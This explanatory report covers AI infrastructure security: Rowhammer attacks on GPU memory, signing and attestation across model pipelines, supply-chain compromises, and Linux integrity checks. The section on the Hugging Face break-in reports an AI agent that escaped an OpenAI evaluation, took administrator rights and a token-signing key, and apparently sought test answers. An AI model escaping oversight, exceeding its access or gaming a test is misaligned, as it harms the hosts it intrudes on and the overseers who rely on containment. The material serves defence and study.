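Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra check bits with the data. The kind in these cards should correct any single flipped bit within a small block and detect any two, but it can miss three or more. Before August 2026, GPU attacks flipped so few bits that two rarely fell in the same block, and Nvidia recommended ECC as the main defence.

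*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that margin by disturbing the target rows much more intensively. On the same A6000 GPU model, it produced thousands of times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. The comparison below uses the paper's figures for flips, all with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, A6000 | Main effect | Works with ECC on? | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
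| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruins a model's accuracy | No | Does not target the host |
| GeForge | 18 | Takes over the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Alters library code, takes over the host | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Takes over the host | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes the GPU or takes over the host | Yes | Yes, with a triple flip |

The team tested four memory banks on each of four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they counted 387 cases of two bit flips within a 16-byte block and two cases of three flips, both on the A5000. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a provider that did not offer the setting. On the A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it missed.

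The GPUThor paper shows the attack gaining full control of the host with ECC enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for all four cards. The flip counts suggest that the A5000 would be at least as vulnerable, but the team could not try the attack on that card.

Even a detected error is a problem, because on these cards it stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the card. The attack caused about one such error an hour. If each repair took 18 minutes, the average reported for GPUs in the cloud, the card would be out of service for roughly five and a half hours a day.

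Detection also comes slightly too late. After a double flip, programs on the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds and could still use the corrupted data, which was long enough for an attacker to take over the host if the IOMMU was off. The ECC circuit treated a triple flip as a single flip, flipped a fourth bit that had been correct, and counted this as a successful repair. Nothing crashed, and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on.

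Nvidia doesn't publish how its ECC works. Lin and colleagues infer from their GPUThor experiments that each 16 bytes of data has one byte of check bits. Either the actual layout is different or some double flips go undetected, because coding theory requires at least nine check bits to guarantee detecting every double flip in 16 bytes, and a byte has only eight.

ECC is still useful. GPUThor needed about a minute from start to finish with ECC off, but with it on, the attacker first had to spend around four days finding suitable bits, and the attack then took under two minutes. The card also counts the errors it corrects during an attack, so an administrator can monitor them, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Turning ECC on seems worth losing a few per cent in speed on any card that runs code from people the owner doesn't trust.

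### Which memory flips, and which hasn't so far

These are all laboratory results. The GPUThor experiments, for example, used only the researchers' own cards and rented machines under their control, and the victims were test programs. The attacker has to run a program on the GPU, so no version of the attack works through a chatbot's text box. A company that has a GPU to itself and runs only its own software is therefore much less exposed than one that shares, but an intruder who gets a program onto the machine with ordinary user rights can still use GPUBreach or GPUThor to gain full control.

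The type of memory matters too. All the successful attacks were on cards with GDDR6, a type made for graphics, but not every GDDR6 card was vulnerable.

| Memory | Flips found | No flips found |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, and newer cards such as the L4 and L40 |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |
| GDDR7 and HBM3 | Not tested | Not tested |

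The third row is fairly weak evidence that HBM, the stacked memory in the data-centre GPUs where the largest models run, is safe. The A6000 went from 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year because the attacks improved, and a method designed for one card's defences may fail on another card that a different method would break. GPUHammer cites tests on special equipment in which HBM2 chips did flip after around 20,000 activations, less than twice the number the A6000 needed.

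The newest types, GDDR7 and HBM3, have error correction built into the memory chips. This hides single flips, which makes an attack harder to develop, but as with the A6000, several flips in one block could still get past it. GPUBreach reports that Nvidia said in a security notice that four generations of its GPUs may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, whose data-centre models use HBM3 or its successor.

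## What does signing at every stage of the pipeline add?

A model can also change before anyone signs it. Suppose Ada's company finishes training `tiny-model` on a Monday and keeps it on a shared server until the release on Friday. On Wednesday, an employee with access to the server swaps in weights that contain a backdoor. Ada doesn't notice the swap and signs the folder on Friday. Users who check the signature will correctly find that Ada signed the files and that they haven't changed since Friday, but the check won't reveal the earlier swap.

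If the training platform had signed the files on Monday, Ada could have checked that signature before adding her own. The check would have failed, and she would have known that the change happened after training ended. An early signature only helps if someone checks it, so each stage has to verify its inputs as well as sign its output. Google recommends checks when a model arrives at a hub, when a team picks it for deployment, and when it becomes the starting point for more training. But OpenSSF notes that nothing indicates whether a model uploaded to a public hub matches what its maker intended during training.

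### One model, six stages

The table follows `tiny-model` as Ada's team turns it into a customer-support assistant and publishes a quantised copy. The digests are invented.

| Stage | Check on entry | Signed claim on exit | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Suppliers' signatures, if there are any | The prepared dataset has root 77d0… | Data pipeline's account |
| Training | Dataset root, digest of the training code | Model e41b… came from dataset 77d0…, with this code and these settings | Training platform |
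| Fine-tuning | Signature on e41b…, root of the support data | Model 5c88… came from e41b… and the support data | Training platform |
| Quantisation | Signature on 5c88… | Model a07d… is a rounded copy of 5c88… | Conversion service |
| Publication | All the claims above, test results for a07d… | OMS signature on a07d… | ada@example.com |
| Deployment | Ada's signature and any claims the customer requires | Model a07d… may run in this service | Customer's security team |

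A dataset can have millions of records, so a Merkle tree suits it well. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes one for labelled audio recordings, in which each leaf is

leaf = SHA-256(sample ID ‖ label ‖ digest of the recording ‖ digest of its features)

The features are numbers computed from the recording for use in training. The training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if even one label has changed. The tree doesn't detect changes made before it was built, which is a reason to sign data earlier too. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency and other agencies published in May 2025, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking.

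At the training stage, the training platform should sign the record, because an engineer could sign a false one. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small platform that works this way. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the inputs, software and results, hashes them all and signs the record. Engineers can't run their own code, because it could tamper with the record, so the prototype can only train TensorFlow models for classification and regression, using workflows its developers have approved. This is a severe restriction for most AI developers, who write their own training code.

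*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) avoids the restriction by running the pipeline in a trusted execution environment. It also links the stages more tightly, because the signed claim for each output includes a hash of the claim for every input. A verifier can therefore start from the finished model and follow the hashes back to the data. Such a chain can also reveal a missing stage. Sun and Evans (2026), two engineers at Dell, present an operational pipeline that detects stages that are unverified or in the wrong order.

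### Quantisation always breaks the signature

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. If the step between values is 0.02, a weight of 0.137 rounds to 0.14, or 7 steps. The file then stores a four-bit 7 in place of a 16-bit number. Almost every byte of the weights changes, so the original signature correctly fails verification on the new file.

A new signed claim can connect the two files. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a format that would look roughly like this for Ada's model:

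```
source model:      sha256  5c88…
quantised model:   sha256  a07d…
method:            GGUF, about four bits per weight
tool:              llama.cpp, build 4567, sha256 19be…
first layer:       largest error 0.0012
```

A user who trusts the conversion service can now trace a07d… back to 5c88…, and from there to the records for fine-tuning and training. Anyone who doesn't trust it can repeat the conversion and compare digests. The tool's digest helps with this by identifying the exact program, including its compiler settings, which is part of the information Liu and Tsai found missing from public repositories. The format has no field for processor type, which Liu and Tsai also consider necessary.

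The proposal also lists each layer's rounding errors, so that a verifier can reject a file whose errors are abnormally large. With a step of 0.02, rounding to the nearest value is never off by more than 0.01, so a larger error means something else happened to the weight. This check catches a careless attacker at the conversion stage, but not one who prepares the original weights so that the model behaves well until someone rounds them normally. Sharif cites research in which an attack on quantised models succeeded 88.7% of the time while passing standard security checks.

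Sharif's document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and submission doesn't imply IETF endorsement. This version, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October. It covers a chain of five records, from training data to each answer, all with P-256 elliptic-curve signatures. The draft leaves post-quantum signatures to a later revision. That revision looks more urgent since the December announcement about elliptic curves.

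### Build records and bills of materials

SLSA provides a standard format for the claim that a known process made a file. It was designed for software builds, but it also fits fine-tuning, with the base model as one of the inputs:

```
subject:        support-model        sha256  5c88…
build type:     fine-tuning job
parameters:     script finetune.py, 3 passes over the data
dependencies:   tiny-model           sha256  e41b…
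                support data         sha256  b3f2…
builder:        training.example.com
```

The person who starts the job chooses the parameters, so a verifier has to compare them with the expected values. The verifier uses the builder's name to identify which platform to trust for the rest.

SLSA defines three levels for builds. At level 1 a record exists, but it may be unsigned and is easy to forge, so it mainly helps to find honest mistakes. At level 2 a hosted platform creates and signs the record, which would have exposed the swap on Wednesday. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate jobs and keep its signing key out of reach of the code in those jobs. Otherwise, a malicious training script might be able to sign a false record.

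Even at level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies. A level 3 record for the support model could therefore name `tiny-model` as a parameter and leave out its digest. The level also applies to only one build, so a carefully fine-tuned model can have level 3 even if nobody knows how its base model was made. SLSA allows this on purpose, since otherwise nobody could reach a level until every earlier supplier had done so.

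A bill of materials is a more detailed inventory of what a product contains. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes one for AI as covering the model's architecture and version, the origin of its training data, its software libraries, and settings such as the level of quantisation. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also list the earlier models that a model was derived from. If someone later finds a flaw in `tiny-model`, a company can search its bills of materials for every product built on that model.

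Without a signature, anyone who can edit the inventory can remove a vulnerable library from it or add a false ancestor. Inventories also vary without tampering, and Radanliev and colleagues cite studies in which different programs produced different lists for the same software. A signature identifies who made the list, and a build record can show how they made it, but someone still has to check whether the list is complete.

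### CoSAI's three levels

The Coalition for Secure AI's September 2025 paper brings these records together. Each of its claims, whether about a model's integrity, provenance or properties, ends with the words "as attested by identity A". If one of A's claims proves false, users can stop trusting A's other claims too.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity:

1. The maker signs the finished model as a single opaque object. Ada's signature on Friday belongs here.
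2. Signatures link each model to the models and data it came from, as the digests in the six-stage table do.
3. The claims also record how the model was made and what properties it has, in a form that software can compare with a company's rules.

A company can reach the first level and still miss the swap on Wednesday, so CoSAI's advice to sign early and verify late matters more than the level. CoSAI also asks hubs to verify models between upload and download, and suggests that they could reject a folder containing files that the manifest doesn't list.

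Rules at the third level can depend on more than what a signature contains. For example, a company might refuse all models in the pickle format, no matter who signed them. Pickle is a Python file format that can run code while a file loads.

### Gates that decide what moves on

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate" to enforce such rules. It is a checkpoint that every model, dataset or software package has to pass before it enters training, fine-tuning or production. It works in four steps:

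1. It checks the file format and refuses to load anything in an unsafe way.
2. It verifies signatures and build records, if there are any.
3. It scans the files and packages for malicious code.
4. For risky items, it can also use reports from security tools, such as an unexpected network connection during a test run.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so the supplier can repackage or sign it. If a test run shows the model trying to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

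This four-page paper from March 2026 proposes a design, but Tan and colleagues report no working gate and no measurements. They plan to test the design on malicious files collected from Hugging Face and on models with backdoors, and to count how often it stops harmless ones. The checks are sensible, but their error rates will be unknown until somebody runs these tests.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, did build and measure a gate, for a narrower problem. Rerunning every test after every small change is expensive, so teams reuse old results. Their gate accepts an old result only if it meets all of these conditions:

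- An approved signer for that particular test signed it.
- The rules for the test and the intended use of the model are the same as before.
- Every listed input has the same digest as in the version up for release.
- The result is a pass and hasn't expired.

They compared it with two simpler gates on nine manipulations. One gate relies on the pipeline's own plan of which tests to run. The other checks that each required result has a valid signature, but not who signed it.

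| Manipulation | Trusts the plan | Checks signatures only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness result comes from an old dataset | Releases | Releases | **Holds** |
| Model team signs its own test result | Releases | Releases | **Holds** |
| Someone changes a fail to a pass after signing | Releases | **Holds** | **Holds** |
| Result has expired | **Holds** | Releases | **Holds** |
| An input that nobody listed has changed | Releases | Releases | Releases |
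| All nine manipulations | 1 held | 3 held | 8 held |

The researchers chose the nine cases and designed the gate with such cases in mind, so stopping eight of them is weak evidence of how many real attacks it would stop. The middle column is more informative, because it shows that a gate checking only for valid signatures let through six of the nine. This was mostly because the signed results were genuine but belonged to another version or deployment, or came from the wrong signer.

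### Inputs that nobody listed

No gate detected the change to an unlisted input. To find out how common this problem is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the history of 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a stage only if one of its listed inputs has changed. In 3.3% of the 38,083 commits (saved changes), DVC would have reused a result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Stages that evaluate models had the highest rate.

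Most of these cases were harmless. The two researchers examined 40 by hand and found a real unlisted input in 36, but the change plausibly affected the result in only 14. That comes to roughly 1.2% of all commits.

One of the projects estimates home values for the tax assessor of Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its developers corrected a line in the script that evaluates the estimates, which had capped certain values at 1 instead of raising them to at least 1. The script wasn't on the stage's list of inputs, so DVC would have kept the old evaluation. The same problem affected 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers added their scripts to the lists in August 2024, and none of the 141 after that. No attack was involved, and an honest signer's signature on the old evaluation would have been valid even though the project no longer used that calculation.

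When a program added all the code that a stage imports to the stage's list of inputs, the problem fell from 3.3% to 0.4% of commits, while the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Rerunning a random 10% of reused stages and fixing each gap this revealed helped much less. It removed at most 22% of the cases, because new files kept creating new gaps. These are public projects, many of them small, so the rates in large companies may differ. But SLSA's best-effort list of dependencies can have the same gaps.

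### Cost

Making the records takes little computing. On the platform that Vandendriessche and colleagues built, each one took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The models were small, and bigger files take longer to hash, but even several minutes would be minor next to weeks of training. Spoczynski and colleagues report that their system slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests on two fairly small models. Checking is faster still, at about 42 microseconds per signed result in Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate, not counting the time to hash the files.

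Coordination may take more effort. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* argues that signing gets much more complicated when data suppliers, fine-tuners and operators all have to vouch for a model that also has interchangeable adapters and prompts. With 20 adapters and 10 prompt templates, a company would need 200 signatures to cover every combination. It could instead sign each part separately, which takes 30 signatures, and sign one rule listing which parts may be used together. Without the rule, an attacker could combine genuine parts that nobody had tested together.

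### Missing claims from earlier stages

Most models today arrive without a full history, so rejecting every model that lacks one isn't realistic yet. A check that required enough information to repeat the rounding exactly would have rejected every repository in Liu and Tsai's sample. CoSAI expects companies at its higher levels to keep receiving models from suppliers at lower ones, and recommends verifying whatever is available.

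A company that receives an unsigned model can still start its own chain by recording the model's digest on arrival and signing everything it does from then on. This can't reveal tampering before the download, but it detects later changes and lets the company find every product that used the model if a problem is discovered later. Tan and colleagues suggest quarantining such models, which leaves a person to decide whether the missing history is acceptable for the task.

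### Claims that pile up

A model may collect a dozen claims over its life. If the maker's signature doesn't cover the claim files, adding a claim doesn't invalidate the signature. Bean points out that a company can also discard a claim without discarding the signature. For models kept in a container registry, Bean recommends storing each claim as a separate item linked to the model, so that the model's identifier in the registry stays the same.

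Replacing a claim is harder than adding one. In a chain like the one in *Atlas*, each claim contains a hash of the claims before it. If a data supplier reissues its claim with a new key, perhaps because the old one was an elliptic-curve key, the hash in the training record no longer matches. Correcting the training record would then break the hashes in later claims that depend on it. The supplier therefore has to keep the old claim available and publish the new one beside it. Chains that refer only to the digests of models and datasets don't have this problem, since a new signature leaves those digests unchanged, but they also don't record which claim the training platform relied on when it accepted the data.

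## What if the signer or the build system is compromised?

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still get a genuine one, either by altering a product before its maker signs it or by taking over an account, key or build system used for signing. Verification then succeeds even though the product is harmful.

### SolarWinds signed the backdoor itself

SolarWinds, an American company, makes Orion, a product for monitoring computer networks. In 2020 attackers got a backdoor into its official, signed updates. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical report from the investigation, they had put malware on a server that built Orion. It worked like this:

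1. Every second, the malware looked for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that runs a build.
2. When it found a copy running, it read that program's memory to see whether the build was for Orion.
3. If so, it checked the digest of one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, and replaced the file with a version containing the backdoor.
4. The compiler built the altered file into the product as usual.
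5. When the build ended, the malware put the original file back.

The attackers probably checked the digest to avoid being discovered. Replacing the wrong version of the file could have broken the build, and SolarWinds's developers would have looked into it.

The evidence points to a compromised build system, although some retellings blame a stolen signing key. CrowdStrike mentions no stolen key, and the attackers didn't need one because SolarWinds signed the finished product itself. ReversingLabs, another security company, examined the timestamps in the signed file and also concluded that it came from the regular build system.

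A signed build record would probably not have revealed the attack, because it would have listed the correct source code and server. Building the same code on a second, independent machine and comparing digests could have revealed it, as long as the build produces identical bytes every time. Quantisation often can, but training usually can't, and repeating it is expensive anyway.

The same trick could work against Ada's training platform. Malware could wait until the training program has checked the dataset's root, swap some records, and restore them afterwards. Hashing the data as the program reads it for training would prevent this, unless the malware can also alter the training program.

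### What a thief can do with a key

A thief who copies a long-lived private key can sign any file on any computer, and the owner may never find out. If the owner does find out and tells users to stop trusting the key, the genuine signatures become useless too, because a bare-key signature has no trusted timestamp to prove that it dates from before the theft.

Sigstore's certificates expire after ten minutes, so there is no old key to steal. An attacker has to control the signer's account or build system at the moment of signing, and can no longer sign once the owner locks them out. But signatures the attacker made before then stay valid, so the owner has to watch the transparency log for them and tell users which digests to refuse.

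### Malicious packages with and without valid provenance

In May 2026 a single attack campaign produced both kinds. It began with TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes on npm, the main download site for JavaScript packages. An entry in GitLab's advisory database lists the three weaknesses involved:

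1. A badly configured script on GitHub ran code from changes that outsiders had proposed, which let the attacker run code inside the project's build system.
2. That code planted files in a cache that the project's own builds also used.
3. During a later build, malicious code read the build's identity token from memory, and the attacker used it to publish packages.

The token does the same job as the one Ada gets when she logs in to sign, so whoever holds it can get a certificate in the project's name. Kurmi (2026), of the security company that detected the attack, found that the malicious packages had valid SLSA level 3 provenance. Level 3 is supposed to keep signing secrets away from the code in a build, but the token, though not a signing key, was nearly as useful as one in this attack.

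The provenance correctly showed that the packages came from TanStack's release pipeline. That helps an investigator work out where to look, but a user who checked the provenance would still have installed malware that steals passwords and keys and uses them to spread.

TanStack didn't detect the attack on its own. According to devtake, an outside researcher reported it after about 20 minutes, and TanStack later wrote, "We need monitoring on our own publishes." Users who wait a day before installing new versions would have avoided this attack, but they also get urgent security fixes a day late.

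The campaign then reached Mistral, a French AI company. The attackers published altered versions of the library that customers' programs use to call Mistral's models. The npm versions didn't work because a setup script referred to a missing file. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to a developer's device and found no impact on its wider infrastructure.

The one on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, was more dangerous. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) describes version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, which ran malicious code as soon as a program on Linux imported it. It stayed online for about three hours. Mistral normally releases the library through Trusted Publishing, which accepts uploads from a named build script instead of relying on a stored password. This upload bypassed that process, and Mistral's repository had no matching commit or release run.

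A rule that accepted only packages from the project's own release pipeline would have stopped the Mistral package but let the TanStack ones through. The rule also has to reject packages with no provenance, since an attacker can leave it out.

TanStack was reportedly the first malicious npm package with valid level 3 provenance, but others with valid provenance soon followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a different package in August, and Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, describes another case in September.

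### Which signers should a rule accept?

A rule that names the expected signer keeps out attackers who sign with their own accounts, but some such rules are too loose.

| Rule for `tiny-model` | Who could still get a bad model accepted? |
|---|---|
| Any valid Sigstore signature | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| The signer's address contains "ada@example.com" | Also the owner of ada@example.com.attacker.net |
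| Exactly ada@example.com, with the expected login service | Ada, or someone who takes over her account |
| One release script, in one repository and branch | Someone who can change the script or what it runs |
| The release script, plus a signed approval from a tester | Someone who compromises or fools both |

The last rule is the safest if the tester examines the model independently and doesn't just approve whatever the release script produces. A thief with Ada's password would then also need the tester's password.

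Rules that identify a repository by name have another weakness. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a flaw involving "slugs", the short text names in web addresses. The affected packages had 10 million downloads. Names are risky in general because an owner can give one up and somebody else may then be able to register it. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub scripts also contain the repository's numeric ID, which a new owner of the name wouldn't get, so a stricter rule can check that too.

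### Old releases and withdrawn ones

Even a strict identity rule lets an attacker replace the current release with an old one that has a known flaw. The simplest defence is to reject everything signed before the fix, which works if the signature has a trusted timestamp.

A more general solution is for the maker to publish a short signed list of what is current. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, works along these lines. For Ada's model, the list might look like this:

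```
model:            tiny-model
list number:      31
newest release:   7      sha256  e41b…
oldest allowed:   6
withdrawn:        sha256  9d14…
expires:          8 December
```

A server that has received list 31 rejects list 30, so an attacker can't bring back a list from before release 5 was ruled out. An attacker could instead block new lists and keep sending list 31, but that list expires on 8 December. After that date, the server detects a problem even if it has never received a newer list.

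Somebody has to sign a new list every few days, and a key used that often is easier to steal. TUF therefore uses a well-protected key to approve releases and a more exposed one only to confirm which list is current. A thief with only the exposed key can keep users on an old list but can't approve a malicious model.

The "withdrawn" line revokes only one release. Certificate authorities also publish lists of revoked certificates, and a program needs a rule for what to do when it can't download the latest list. If it continues without the list, an attacker can get around a revocation by blocking the download, but if it stops, a network fault can hold up every deployment. Stopping seems right for a new release, which can usually wait an hour.

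Revocation also has no effect on a model already in memory. If Ada withdraws release 6, a service that has already loaded it will keep using it until it checks the revocation list again.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. It had escaped from a security evaluation at OpenAI, and Hugging Face believes it was trying to steal the answers to the test. According to the company's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent got in by using a dataset's settings to make Hugging Face's own processing program reveal secret keys and later run the agent's code.

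noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes how far it got. It gained administrator rights over several internal clusters and write access to source code. It also found a key that signed login tokens, so it could make valid tokens for itself. Short-lived tokens are no protection against a thief who can issue new ones.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. According to the company's later report, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. The company also found no unauthorised changes to source code, and its published packages and container images matched their expected digests.

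*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against treating these findings as one, since the agent had write access to some source code even though Hugging Face found no unauthorised change. The matching digests are good evidence that the packages and images weren't altered, if the agent couldn't edit the expected values. For the models, the public has to rely mostly on the company's own investigation.

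Signatures made before upload let users check the files themselves. If Ada signs `tiny-model` on her own system and then uploads it, an intruder at the hub can replace the files but can't sign the replacements as Ada. A signature that the hub adds after upload offers less protection, because the intruder may also get the hub's signing key. This agent was looking for test answers, but an intruder with similar access and a different aim might have targeted the models.

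### What scanning adds

Scanners check files for known malware, dangerous formats and suspicious code. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) argues that neither scanning nor signing is enough alone. A scan describes what a model contained at the time, and a signature shows that the model a company deploys is still the same one.

Pearcy uses SolarWinds as an example of a product that was signed but never verified to be safe. The example supports scanning less than it seems to, because the attackers wrote their code to blend in, and an ordinary scan might well have passed it. Pearcy also works for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner.

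ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that appeared on Hugging Face on 24 November. Its configuration file pointed to Python files that stole passwords and keys. Loading the model with `trust_remote_code=True` ran those files before any weights loaded. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second malicious model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and the researchers who found them knew of no victims.

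A company that loads models only from named signers would have refused both models, regardless of the scan results. But if a named signer's account is stolen, the signature check will pass, and a scan may be the only way to catch the malicious code. It makes sense to scan a model when it arrives and sign the result together with the model's digest, so each server can check the signature quickly instead of repeating the scan. When the scanner improves, the company can scan the model again and use the digest to find every server that runs it.

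Neither method reliably catches a model that someone poisoned during training, because the flaw is already in the weights when an honest maker signs them. Signatures help once someone discovers the poisoning by other means. The digest identifies every exact copy of the model, and signed training records show which other models used the same data. The maker then has to train a clean version and withdraw the old one.

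### Quantum-resistant signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an elliptic-curve private key from the public key, so a forger wouldn't need to break in anywhere. Discarding the private key after signing, as Sigstore does, wouldn't help, because the public key remains in the certificate. The forger would also have to fake the timestamp and the log entry, but the services that sign those typically use elliptic-curve keys too.

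Models can stay in use for years, so their signatures need to last. ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum signature methods that NIST standardised in 2024, produces signatures of about 3.3 kilobytes at its middle security level, compared with 64 bytes for P-256. That is negligible beside gigabytes of weights. The digests don't change, so a maker can sign an existing manifest again with a new key, preferably while users can still trust the old signature.

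## How can a computer keep checking its files and programs while they run?

In the earlier timeline, an intruder changed `tokenizer.json` on day 12, and the service loaded the altered file on day 20 because nothing had checked it since day 1. Linux can prevent this by checking each part of a file whenever a program reads it from disk. But the operating system does that checking, so an intruder who has altered the operating system can turn it off. A reliable check therefore has to begin with the first code that runs when the machine starts.

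### From power-on to the operating system

Secure boot blocks software whose signature is missing or wrong. The firmware, the built-in software that runs first, verifies the signature on the bootloader, and the bootloader verifies the signature on the kernel (the core of the operating system). Secure boot still accepts anything a trusted key has signed, including an old kernel with a known flaw, unless someone has revoked it.

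Measured boot blocks nothing and instead produces the record behind a hardware attestation. As each piece of software measures the next, it sends the result to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or an isolated part of the processor. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, explain that a TPM has 24 registers for these measurements. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register with a new measurement:

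new register value = SHA-256(old register value ‖ measurement)

Here is one register during a normal start, with invented digests:

```
power-on                                   0000…
bootloader    SHA-256(0000… ‖ 52bd…)   =   8e17…
kernel        SHA-256(8e17… ‖ c6f0…)   =   a93b…
```

If someone has altered the bootloader, the register holds, say, 30d2… after the first step instead of 8e17…. Once running, the altered bootloader can send the TPM any measurement, but to hide the change it would need one that turns 30d2… into a93b…, and finding one is infeasible. It also can't reset the register, which returns to zero only when the machine restarts. Detection depends on the code that makes the first measurement, because that code could report the digest of a clean bootloader while starting an altered one. Manufacturers therefore protect that code from ordinary software.

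A TPM can also "seal" a secret, releasing it only when chosen registers hold the expected values. A company could seal the key to an encrypted model so that a machine with an altered kernel can't read the model.

### Checking each block on every read

Once the kernel is running, two of its features can protect files with a Merkle tree. dm-verity covers a whole read-only disk, and fs-verity covers individual files on a disk that is otherwise writable.

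A 131 GB model, for example, has about 65 billion 16-bit weights. Both features usually work with blocks of 4,096 bytes, so the model has about 32 million of them. One block has room for 128 SHA-256 digests, so the digests of the model's blocks fill about 250,000 further blocks. The digests of those fill 1,953 blocks, then 16, then one, and hashing that last block gives the root. The whole tree takes up about 1 GB, less than 1% of the size of the model.

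When a program reads a block from disk, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the hash stored in the tree. It then checks each higher level until it reaches one it has already verified. According to the Linux kernel's documentation of fs-verity, when a program reads a file in order, the kernel needs only the lowest comparison about 127 times out of 128. If a hash doesn't match, the read fails with an error, and the program never receives the altered data.

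With fs-verity on, the kernel would have refused to open `tokenizer.json` for writing on day 12. An intruder with administrator rights could have written to the disk underneath the file system, but the read on day 20 would have failed. An intruder could still have deleted the file and put an ordinary one in its place, because fs-verity doesn't stop programs from reading unprotected files. To detect this, the loading program has to get the file's digest from the kernel and compare it with a value from a trusted source. Getting the digest takes the same time for a file of any size, because the kernel has already built the tree.

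The program should then read from the file it has already opened. Thistle, a company that sells security software for devices, publishes a simple model loader that doesn't do this. One program verifies the file's signature, and the loader then passes the file's location to a second program, which opens the file again. The file could be changed between the check and the second opening, a textbook security flaw, although Thistle's guide promises that a device "never loads a tampered or unauthorized model".

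The fs-verity digest differs from the one in an OMS manifest, because it comes from a tree and also covers details such as the file's size. A company that receives Ada's model can connect the two if it works in the right order:

1. Turn on fs-verity, which makes the files read-only.
2. Verify Ada's signature on the files.
3. Record the fs-verity digests and sign that record.

If the company verified the signature first, the files could change before fs-verity fixed their contents.

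Only file systems on local disks currently support fs-verity, so a model on shared network storage has to be copied to the server first. dm-verity avoids the problem of replacement files because it covers everything on the disk, but every update to the model needs a new disk image. Someone also has to authenticate the root digest, usually by signing it or including it in the settings that secure boot protects. The Linux kernel's *dm-verity* documentation describes an option for machines with little computing power that checks each block only the first time it is read. This option detects changes made while the disk was offline but misses later ones, so it loses the main advantage over a single check at the start.

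### A record of every program that runs

dm-verity and fs-verity protect only what somebody has set them up to protect. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), another part of the Linux kernel, applies a set of rules to the whole machine. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes three things that a rule can make it do when a program opens or runs a file:

- Measurement: IMA hashes the file, adds the digest to a log and extends a TPM register with it, usually number 10.
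- Appraisal: IMA compares the file with a stored signature or digest, and can refuse access if they don't match.
- Audit: IMA writes the digest to the system's audit log, along with the user and the program that opened the file.

The log is in ordinary memory, where an intruder with administrator rights might be able to edit it. But anyone who has the log can start from zero, extend with each entry in turn, and compare the result with register 10. An edited log gives a different result. IMA also marks unreliable measurements. If one program has a file open for writing while another is reading it, IMA adds an entry of zeros to the log.

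How useful this is for an AI model depends on which files IMA's rules cover. The example rules in Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* cover programs, code libraries and kernel modules, so IMA wouldn't record weights, tokenizers or prompt templates. The rules also skip the layered file system that containers normally run from, because measuring containers creates many log entries that nobody has approved. If a company copied these rules unchanged, its model server could pass every check even though the log contained neither the model nor much of the serving code. The company would need to add a rule for the model's folder.

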